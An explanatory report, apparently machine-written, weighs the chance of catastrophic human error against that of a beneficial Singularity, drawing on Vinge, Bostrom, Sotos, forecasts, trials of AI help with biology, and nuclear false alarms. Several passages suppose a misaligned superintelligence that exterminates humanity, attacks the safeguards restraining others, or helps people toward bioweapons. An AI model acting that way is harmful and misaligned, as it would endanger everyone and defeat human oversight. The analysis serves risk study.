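# Whether catastrophic human error is more likely than a beneficial Singularity, and how to weigh the two

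## What exactly is being compared?

The Singularity is the point at which technology produces minds that surpass humans in every intellectual respect, after which events become hard to foresee. Some people hope such minds will cure disease, end poverty and make humanity safer. Others doubt that humanity will get that far, because an accidental war, a germ that escapes from a laboratory or a badly built machine could ruin civilisation first. A catastrophic error and a beneficial Singularity may both happen, or neither may. The two categories also overlap, since a mistake in building a superhuman mind would involve both human error and the Singularity.

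### The Singularity, and what makes one beneficial

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the idea of the Singularity its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He named four ways this might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might do so together, people might become so closely coupled to machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

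A Singularity would differ from other important inventions because superhuman minds could invent still more capable minds, each in less time than the last. Vinge quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge doubted that condition would hold, because he thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also insisted that superhuman minds were essential to a Singularity. Without them, he thought, faster progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. A run of new medicines or very cheap energy, however welcome, is therefore not a Singularity.

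Vinge (2007), in the talk notes *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, defined the Singularity more briefly as the idea that people may create, or become, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and that what follows is as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. The workable reading of "unimaginable" is "hard to foresee", because if nobody could know anything about what follows, nobody could put a probability on its being good, and the comparison would be impossible. Vinge did not hold strictly to the stronger reading either. Vinge likened the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and thought that people were free to set the initial conditions and so make the result less hostile to them.

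The definition covers both welcome and unwelcome change. Vinge thought a post-human era could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening, given how humans treat animals. The best he could ask for was that humans would become their own successors, that those who stayed unaltered would be treated kindly, and that lives would last as long as the universe allowed. Even this outcome disturbed him. A mind that grows for thousands of years might feel little kinship with the person it once was, and he doubted that the usual notions of good and evil would fit such a world.

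A usable standard has to be more modest than that, so this report defines a beneficial Singularity as a transition to superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest) that leaves people alive, free and much better off. This excludes comfortable captivity and a future in which machines flourish and humans are gone, although some philosophers would judge the latter more kindly. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, allows that the replacement of humanity by another intelligent and sentient kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She also discusses a wider notion of a good outcome, the "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. That notion covers the whole future, while the standard used here is mostly about what happens to people.

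### Degrees of catastrophe

"Catastrophe" also needs a definition, because it covers events that differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the research review *Extinction of the human species*, notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another at the deaths of 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 17 million to 100 million people, meets the first threshold but falls well short of the second. From here on, "global catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the definition used in the main forecasting tournament on these risks.

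Collapse is worse. Some people survive, but there is a deep and lasting loss of population, technology and organisation. Extinction is worse still. A further term, existential catastrophe, partly overlaps with these and most often causes confusion. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) divided global disasters into endurable ones, from which humanity can recover, and terminal ones, from which it cannot. He counted a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as endurable, but stressed that this did not make them acceptable. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

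So permanence matters more here than the number of dead. Extinction qualifies, and Greaves adds cases without extinction: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or an oppressive regime that technology allows to rule the whole world for ever. An enormous death toll may not be enough. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, more than twice the toll that counts as a global catastrophe, though other modellers expect less soot from such wars and milder effects. Yet Bostrom had earlier classed a war between those two countries as not existential, because he thought it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

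Nobody living just after a collapse or a takeover could be certain which kind of disaster it was, because that depends on whether their descendants recover. Greaves makes this point about a dictatorship that seems permanent but might turn out to be short-lived.

### Error and terror

Unlike an asteroid strike, the catastrophes at issue here are self-inflicted, meaning that human action causes them. The British astronomer Martin Rees divides them into error, which people cause by mistake, and terror, which they cause on purpose. *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’* (Jones 2023) gives the usual examples. In a case of error, a laboratory might leak a virus that it altered to understand pandemics, or a team might give a superintelligence goals that lead it to wipe out humankind. A cult that spreads an engineered virus to kill as many people as it can would be a case of terror.

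Catastrophic error requires only ordinary people with powerful tools, whereas terror requires someone who wants mass destruction and is competent enough to cause it. This is part of why Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, suggested that if people destroy the Earth, they will probably do it by mistake. The tools can be everyday systems. Rees (2017), in *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, began with electricity grids, air traffic control and supply chains, whose failure could empty the shops within days, before moving on to altered viruses and machines that might "go rogue". He remarked that some experts worry more about real stupidity than about artificial intelligence.

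The line between accident and attack is not always clear. States that keep nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert do so on purpose, but a resulting war could still be an accident. Bostrom mentions governments that deliberately make their weapons risky so that an opponent fears a war neither side would choose. Jones has a different objection, that the two categories leave out damage that no small group causes. People who burned fossil fuels before anyone understood the climate did harm without knowing it, which is an error in a fairly ordinary sense. Most people who burn them now know about the harm and continue, which is neither an accident nor an attack, though many would call it a mistake.

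Sometimes the facts needed to classify an event are missing. Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Covid-19 did far more damage than that, but the terms excluded natural pandemics. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), the two men explained that they agreed at once to leave the bet unsettled because they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, even though most experts still thought the virus had jumped from animals. They added that the bet might never be settled. We may therefore never know whether to count a disaster that killed millions as human error.

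### Four futures

Natural disasters aside, there are four ways for things to go, if one sorts them by what happens first.

| Future | Beneficial Singularity? | Self-inflicted catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| A good Singularity | Yes | Not before it |
| A bad Singularity | No | Yes, and an error if its builders meant no harm |
| Another catastrophe first | Only after a recovery | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

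Vinge's 1993 paper describes the good and the bad Singularity, but his 2007 talk is the better guide to futures without one, because it set out to imagine them. He called their common background the Age of Failed Dreams. In it, programmers never learn to write software that makes proper use of their hardware. Large projects fail so completely that no amount of money can hide it, and a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system brings a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Demand for better chips dries up, so the chips stop improving, although no physical limit stands in the way. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts are asking where the Singularity went. This explanation is a product of 2007, but the same category includes any future in which something else keeps superhuman minds from appearing, even a decision not to build them. Vinge himself thought that a ban would only ensure that somebody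 else got them first.

Three scenarios branch off from there. In A Return to MADness, environmental stress drives states back to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War policy under which each side deters the other by threatening annihilation. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world got through the years from 1970 to 1990, when tens of thousands of warheads might have gone off within days, "perhaps without any conscious political trigger". The scenario ends in one "bad afternoon". In the summary of *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) by the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, humanity blasts itself back to the Stone Age and gradually dwindles to extinction.

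The Golden Age is the hopeful scenario, and the clearest case of neither catastrophe nor Singularity. Population settles peacefully at around 3 billion, education and communication spread good sense, and everyone comes to have a high standard of living. People may also live much longer. Vinge favoured this because someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to care about the year 2500.

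He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible. In that scenario, disasters knock civilisation down, it recovers, and the cycle begins again. He did not claim to know how deep the falls would go or how long they would last, but he thought the worst could probably kill everyone. This scenario fits the table less neatly than the others because one of the recoveries might lead to a Singularity.

These scenarios also show that the chances of catastrophe and of a Singularity affect each other. Vinge thought that humanity's chances of surviving the century might be worse without a Singularity, because the environmental and military threats would remain. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore cannot treat the Singularity as an independent event.

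At the top of his notes, Vinge wrote that he still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". He was ranking only the futures in which no catastrophe happens. For the rest, he referred his audience to Rees's book *Our Final Hour* and said only that many catastrophic scenarios were plausible. His ranking therefore doesn't settle whether catastrophe is more likely than a Singularity. It would hold if catastrophe had an 80% chance, a Singularity 15% and all the quieter futures together 5%, and also if those chances were 5%, 60% and 35%. The Long Now summary drops the qualification and says Vinge called a Singularity the most likely outcome, which is a much stronger claim.

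He also did not say "beneficial". He could treat the Singularity as non-catastrophic partly because he doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity. According to the same summary, he expected them to be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since humans can function without massive connectivity. When asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, he said, "About four hours." His expectation was a guess about the motives of minds he had himself called unimaginable, and fourteen years earlier he had listed extinction among the possible results.

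### Three choices that decide what the question means

Which outcome is more likely can depend on how severe a catastrophe must be to count. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a 2022 tournament among specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on shorter-range questions. The median specialist gave a 20% chance of global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, so human error accounts for only part of them. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures and puts a beneficial Singularity by 2100 at 5% should think it less likely than a global catastrophe but more likely than extinction. Rees also distinguished extinction from lesser catastrophes in a talk published by the New Statesman (2014). He said that when he wrote his book, he did not think humanity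 would wipe itself out, but did think it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks.

The next choice is whether a mistake in building AI counts as human error. Bostrom and Jones both describe a badly programmed superintelligence as its makers' mistake, and no other label seems to fit. Counting such mistakes can change the result. In a made-up example, there is a 30% chance of a good Singularity, 15% of a bad one, 20% of another catastrophe happening first and 35% of no Singularity or catastrophe, and human error causes every disaster. A good Singularity is then more likely than catastrophic error if AI mistakes are left out (30% to 20%), but less likely if they are counted (30% to 35%). The comparison should include AI mistakes but also show them separately, because a decision to build AI faster or slower may raise the risk from them while lowering other risks, or the reverse.

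The comparison also depends on the period it covers. Vinge's window for the Singularity closed in 2030, the tournament's forecasts ran to 2100, and the graphs in the 2007 talk covered 50,000 years in each direction. Over a long enough period, disaster is almost certain. Greaves points out that extinction must come eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction is worth calling a catastrophe. A fair comparison has to use the same dates for both outcomes and specify whether the question is what will happen by a certain year or what will happen first. If a war kills a billion people in 2040, and the survivors rebuild and reach a good Singularity in 2090, both outcomes will have happened by 2100, but the catastrophe will have come first.

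## How can small chances of error add up to a likely catastrophe?

The pessimistic case does not depend on reckless people. It needs only a large number of careful ones, each with a small chance of making a fatal mistake. Suppose that N people each have the power to end civilisation, and that each has a probability p of doing so in any one year. One person gets through one year harmlessly with probability 1 − p. If the people act independently, civilisation lasts T years only when all N of them get through all T years, so 1 − p has to be multiplied by itself NT times:

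chance of survival = (1 − p)^(NT)

When p is small, this is very close to e^(−NpT), where e is about 2.718. The product NpT is the expected number of fatal mistakes over the whole period, if civilisation could continue after each one. When NpT reaches 3, the chance of survival is about 5%. If p halves but N doubles, the chance of survival stays the same.

Rees, in his book *Our Final Hour*, imagined millions of people with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine. A similar thought experiment puts the button on the phones of 10 billion people, none of whom wants to press it. If each has a one-in-100-million chance of pressing it by accident during the century, the expected number of accidents is 100, and the chance of survival is a decimal point followed by more than 40 zeros. Suppose instead that only 500 people have the button, and that each has a 1% chance of pressing it per decade.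 The chance of surviving ten years is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. Doom is therefore 99% likely, even though each person would make a fatal slip only about once in a thousand years. The chance of survival falls below one half within 17 months.

The formula holds for attacks as well as accidents. Anyone able to destroy civilisation on purpose could also do it by mistake, and so could a larger number of people who would never try. Error isn't necessarily the greater threat, though, because an attacker is trying to succeed and so has a much higher p. One malicious person with a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe is about as dangerous as 10,000 well-meaning people who each have a one in 100,000 chance.

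### Sotos's median lifetime

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, used this arithmetic to argue that people worry too much about superintelligence. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calculated how long it takes for the chance of survival to fall to one half. Setting (1 − p)^(NT) equal to 0.5, taking logarithms and solving for T gives:

median lifetime = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − p))

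For small p, the median lifetime is roughly 0.69 divided by Np. Sotos assumed that p was one in a million per year, which he thought was probably too low, and counted only people who knew how to cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation. With 3,000 such people, the median lifetime is 231 years. One more agent, human or machine, shortens it by 28 days. The loss from each added agent is roughly inversely proportional to the square of N, as the table shows for several of his values of N.

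| People able to end civilisation | Where the number comes from | Median lifetime | Loss from one more agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,755 | People and families with at least $1 billion, in case the work needs capital | About 250 years | 33 days |
| 3,000 | Sotos's basic example | 231 years | 28 days |
| 30,000 | Ten times as many | 23 years | Under 7 hours |
| 180,000 | Authors of five or more papers on genetic techniques, 2008–2015 | Just under 4 years | 11 minutes |

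The last row looks doubtful. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation since the start of 2016, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of reaching October 2026. Either the number of people capable of ending it or their yearly chance of doing so is probably smaller, although our survival is limited evidence for this because only survivors can make the calculation.

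Sotos treats a superintelligence as agent 3,001 because he separates the mind that makes decisions (the "central system") from the means by which it acts (the "peripheral systems"), such as weapons, laboratories and words. A mind with no connection to the outside world cannot hurt anyone. Stalin, with only a human mind, used the Soviet security apparatus to kill about a million people in two years. A new superintelligence would at first have only the peripheral systems people had already built. Before it arrived, people could do the same damage with "savant" software, programs that far outperform humans in only one or a few domains.

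Sotos allows that a machine might be more dangerous than a biologist. In his model, an agent with k times the usual p counts as k people, as long as no agent's p exceeds about 0.1. A superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as a biologist would cut the median lifetime from 231 years to 224, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". A machine with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation would count as 50,000 people, but he thinks it more likely that 50,000 actual people would gain that power, and sooner. He adds that if people already have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a murderous machine can raise the risk by at most one percentage point.

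Sotos therefore argues that money and effort should go first to limiting how many people can misuse the most dangerous peripheral systems, above all biotechnology. He considers it equally urgent, but probably harder, to find social arrangements that make people less likely to misuse them. He calls concerns about superintelligence "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous". Limits on dangerous tools might even hinder a superintelligence, since it could need materials that take time to obtain, which would give people a chance to stop it. He dismisses the idea of building a benevolent superintelligence for protection as hubris.

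Sotos's own formula undercuts the title of his paper. Adding the machine with a 5% yearly chance to the 3,000 biologists cuts the median lifetime from 231 years to 13, so the machine is unimportant only if its p is small. The ceiling is also a poor guide to priorities, since a danger may add little to the total only because other dangers are so large. Sotos accepts the odd consequence that advances in software might reduce the threat from superintelligence by making biotechnology more dangerous first, though this would make nobody safer. The machine also matters more if we control biotechnology better. If people followed his advice and cut the number of dangerous biologists from 3,000 to 30, the median lifetime would be about 23,000 years without the machine but only 14 with it.

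### Where the calculation can fail

All these figures assume that somebody actually has the means to end civilisation. Sotos calls it reasonable to suppose that a microbe capable of this could exist, and says that nobody can rule it out, but that falls short of showing that it does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no individual can ever end civilisation, whatever they do. The chance of survival then becomes:

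0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p)^(NT)

The second part can shrink towards zero but cannot go below it, so the chance of survival stays above 50% whether N is 3,000, 3 million or 3 billion. This means there is no median lifetime. With Sotos's 3,000 people, the chance of survival is 75% after 231 years.

More generally, using a single best guess for p exaggerates the danger over long periods. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the average is one in a million. With that average, the formula gives 3,000 people a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 years without disaster. Calculating the chance for each case separately and then averaging the results gives 50%. This is only limited reassurance, because it covers only harm that individuals can do, and the 50% has to allow for future inventions as well as present ones.

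The formula also assumes that people err independently. Suppose instead that the 500 button-holders all follow the same manual, and that there is a 1% chance per decade that the manual contains a fatal mistake. Then either all of them fail or none do. Each person's risk is the same as before, but the chance of doom within ten years falls from 99% to 1%. Real mistakes lie somewhere between fully independent and fully shared. Shared causes can also raise the risk. A war might make everyone more dangerous at once, and where disaster requires several safeguards to fail, a common-mode failure can disable them all together.

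N and p are also unlikely to stay the same for centuries. If the danger from Sotos's 3,000 people shrank by 2% a year, civilisation would have an 86% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. If the number of people instead doubled every ten years, civilisation's median lifetime would fall from 231 years to 41. Sotos expects the number to grow and doubts that defences will keep up. A microbe can spread before anyone has a countermeasure, living things are easier to break than to repair, treatments have to be safe, and defenders must prepare for every method of attack while an attacker needs only one. These are good reasons for concern, but he doesn't measure the gap between attack and defence. He also says that the wish to reduce sickness drives the vast majority of biotechnology, so defenders should have far more people and money.

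Multiplying probabilities can also support optimism. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* notes that a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds less than 1% of the time. This is a reason to expect a low p, especially among unskilled people, but the formula still applies. A hundred independent attempts at those odds would have a better than even chance of at least one success. A skilled team would also do better at every step. Accidents can skip most of the steps, because a working laboratory may already have a dangerous germ, and germs sometimes escape.

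### Is a superintelligence just one more agent?

Sotos's count treats the machine as one separate actor, but software is easy to copy. A thousand copies might behave like a thousand agents, but if they shared a flaw, they might all act the same way, and the assumption of independence would fail. A very capable machine might also have a yearly p well above 0.1, where Sotos's shortcut of counting it as k people no longer works. He accepts that the machine might invent new means of destruction, though he thinks it wouldn't need them while the existing ones are unprotected. It could also attack the safeguards that restrain everyone else.

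The machine's effect on other people could matter far more than its own p. If its advice made each of Sotos's 3,000 biologists just 1% less dangerous, the median lifetime would grow by more than two years, about thirty times the 28 days lost by adding the machine as an ordinary agent. If it made them 1% more dangerous, the lifetime would shrink by about as much. In a beneficial Singularity, one more agent would make civilisation last longer, for example by finding cures or catching mistakes before they spread. Raising N by one cannot represent that benefit. Sotos recognises the harmful side of a machine's influence on people when he warns that savant software will put biotechnology within reach of more of them.

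### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Whether individuals could ever end civilisation depends partly on future inventions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can uninvent it.

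Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would eventually have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. Some people would then have used the bomb out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened. In his optimistic version, many cities are lost and the survivors live under constant surveillance, without glass or electricity.

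Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if nothing ever threatened humanity with extinction.

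A world can be vulnerable in several ways. Mass destruction might become easy, as in the story of the simple bomb. New weapons might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. The case closest to pure error is what Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden danger that its makers overlook. Even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the risks. He compares this with the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because the scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The Manhattan Project had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If the mistake had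 been in that calculation instead, a single test could have ended human history, even without thousands of people each running a small risk.

Having fewer dangerous people helps much more in Sotos's model than in Bostrom's estimate. In Sotos's model, halving N doubles the median lifetime. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how deadly such a weapon would be. One person might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to about 1,200. Halving the number of would-be attackers helps only if it takes them from just above the number needed to just below it.

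Bostrom therefore looks to policing that could prevent almost any dangerous act, and to global governance strong enough to restrain states. His most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He says that he has left out most of the arguments against such measures and that a full assessment would have to include them, though critics often read the illustration as a recommendation. He also says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

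Some critics object to Bostrom's urn metaphor because one invention can change how dangerous another is. A cheap vaccine or better protective equipment might make a catastrophic technology less destructive, and slower research might delay it. That is a fair point, but inventing an antidote is much quicker than getting it to everyone, and a single release of a germ could do its damage before everyone has it. Bostrom proposes speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which requires people to tell them apart in advance and governments to act on the difference.

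The more serious objection to mass surveillance is that a state able to watch everyone might use its power to entrench itself. A permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, so surveillance could prevent a devastating attack and still leave people worse off in the long run. Anyone who proposes it has to explain how citizens would control those doing the watching and take the power back once the danger had passed.

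The hypothesis is also very hard to test. No number of harmless inventions could refute it, because the black ball might always be the next one. It sets no date either, so even if it is true, a beneficial Singularity might come first. (The related "fragile world hypothesis" places the danger in civilisation's own growing complexity, rather than in a particular invention.)

### How many people have the means?

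Nobody knows N for biotechnology, and it could be zero. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether AI enables untrained people to do work that used to require expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use leading large language models (the programs behind chatbots) and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled parts of a difficult virology procedure.

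AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate handicap to a substantial advantage.

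So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The investigators had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also made the trial easier than real life by providing the laboratory and materials and setting the tasks separately, so even the successful participants did not show that they could carry out a whole project alone. But the models date from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them.

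The result surprised people who had followed the models' test scores. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the investigators recalled that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain from experience and find hard to put into words. Another is that the advice was bad. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, whereas 2026 models were more accurate. If poor advice was a large part of the problem, the barrier is already getting lower. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, similarly warn against relying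 on inexperience as a safeguard. Neither argument replaces a new trial, and no published trial has yet tested novices with 2026 models in a physical laboratory.

AI helps much more with work on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did even better without human help. On one virology test, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28% and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review this evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital rather than physical work.

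Studies disagree on how much AI helps people plan and prepare attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one study in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found little or no effect. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), specialists graded attack plans by people with minimal training. The study confirmed a material benefit from AI for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Automation might eventually reduce the need for practical skill. But Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still had to build, supply and repair a recent lab run by AI agents, and that its makers did not show that novices could do dangerous work with it.

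Putting any of these ratios straight into Sotos's formula would be a mistake, because being 1.4 times as likely to complete a laboratory task does not make a person 1.4 times as likely to end civilisation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Most such outbreaks would also fall far short of a global catastrophe.

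These studies also deal mainly with deliberate attacks rather than accidents. An accident is more likely to begin with trained people who already handle dangerous germs than with a novice. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give such experts speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting rather than basic competence. Faster work could mean more experiments and so more chances of a fatal mistake, while better troubleshooting could make each experiment safer. None of the trials measured which effect is larger.

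## How close have nuclear and laboratory accidents come to catastrophe?

Trained people have handled nuclear weapons since 1945 and dangerous germs for even longer, and their mistakes are the best direct evidence of how often a small error grows into a disaster. No mistake has started a nuclear war, but one involving an influenza virus probably caused a pandemic in 1977, and nobody has ruled out a laboratory origin for Covid-19. Most other errors stopped early, and experts disagree about whether good design or luck was responsible.

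### Three nuclear false alarms

The United States and Russia keep missiles ready to launch at short notice, so that an enemy cannot destroy them on the ground. This creates a risk of inadvertent war, in which one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars track missiles in flight. If both indicate an attack, leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back.

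Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet strike on its way. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would run a nuclear war, but he was not on board. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

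The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, includes former CIA director Robert Gates's account of a false warning of a Soviet missile attack. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. The aide then called back and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, the aide called again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

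NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation crossed into the live warning display. Nobody fully explained why, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, an account that many histories repeat but the National Security Archive calls a distortion. The satellites and radars prevented anything worse because they were still working independently of the faulty display. Accounts also differ on how long the doubt lasted. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives six minutes, while a later National Security Archive posting says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

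The second alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. A Soviet satellite indicated a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had to decide whether to report an attack. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing, so he treated the warning as false. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. In this case the sensor itself failed, and Petrov's judgment stopped the error before it reached anyone with the power to launch.

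A false alarm went further on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the northern coast of Norway on a path that resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, since a nuclear explosion at high altitude might blind Russian radars. Russia's nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorise a launch. The alarm ended when Russia's satellites found no further launches. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments. Norway had warned Russia about it in advance, but nobody had told the radar operators.

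How close these alarms came to war depends on what the next people in the chain of command would have done. Carter had not yet heard about the 1979 warning, and Petrov's superiors might have been as sceptical as he was. Yeltsin was alerted, but he waited. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) note in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that specialists disagree about the historical record. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many incidents had come quite close to nuclear war, whereas Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had.

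Accounts also disagree about how close a Soviet submarine came to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on the submarine, and its captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. In one version, the officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to let him fire and so prevented a war. The submarine's communications officer later agreed that Arkhipov had calmed the captain down, but said the crew had never been close to launching the torpedo on purpose.

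False alarms were common. Five weeks before the November 1979 alarm, a radar on the US West Coast reported with high confidence that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski about it that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put stray 2s into messages that should have reported zero missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

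### From false alarms to a yearly probability

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, turned this kind of record into a yearly probability for war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to coincide before a system fails. In simplified form, the calculation is:

yearly rate of inadvertent war = false alarms per year × chance that officers pass an alarm up to the leaders × chance that the leaders launch

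NORAD responds to signs of a missile attack with up to three conferences. The first sign leads to a "missile display conference", at which operators check the data. If a second type of sensor agrees, officers hold a "threat assessment conference". The president joins only at the third stage, a "missile attack conference". The United States is not known to have ever held one, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one in Russia, prompted by the Norwegian rocket. They assumed that Russian procedures work in roughly the same way.

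| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year in each country | US figures for 1977–1983 |
| Second-level alarms | None in some years, two in others | The same US figures |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Between one and three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch at a false alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | No known case |
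| Chance that leaders launch at a false alarm in calm times | About 33% on average | One case, in which Yeltsin did not launch |

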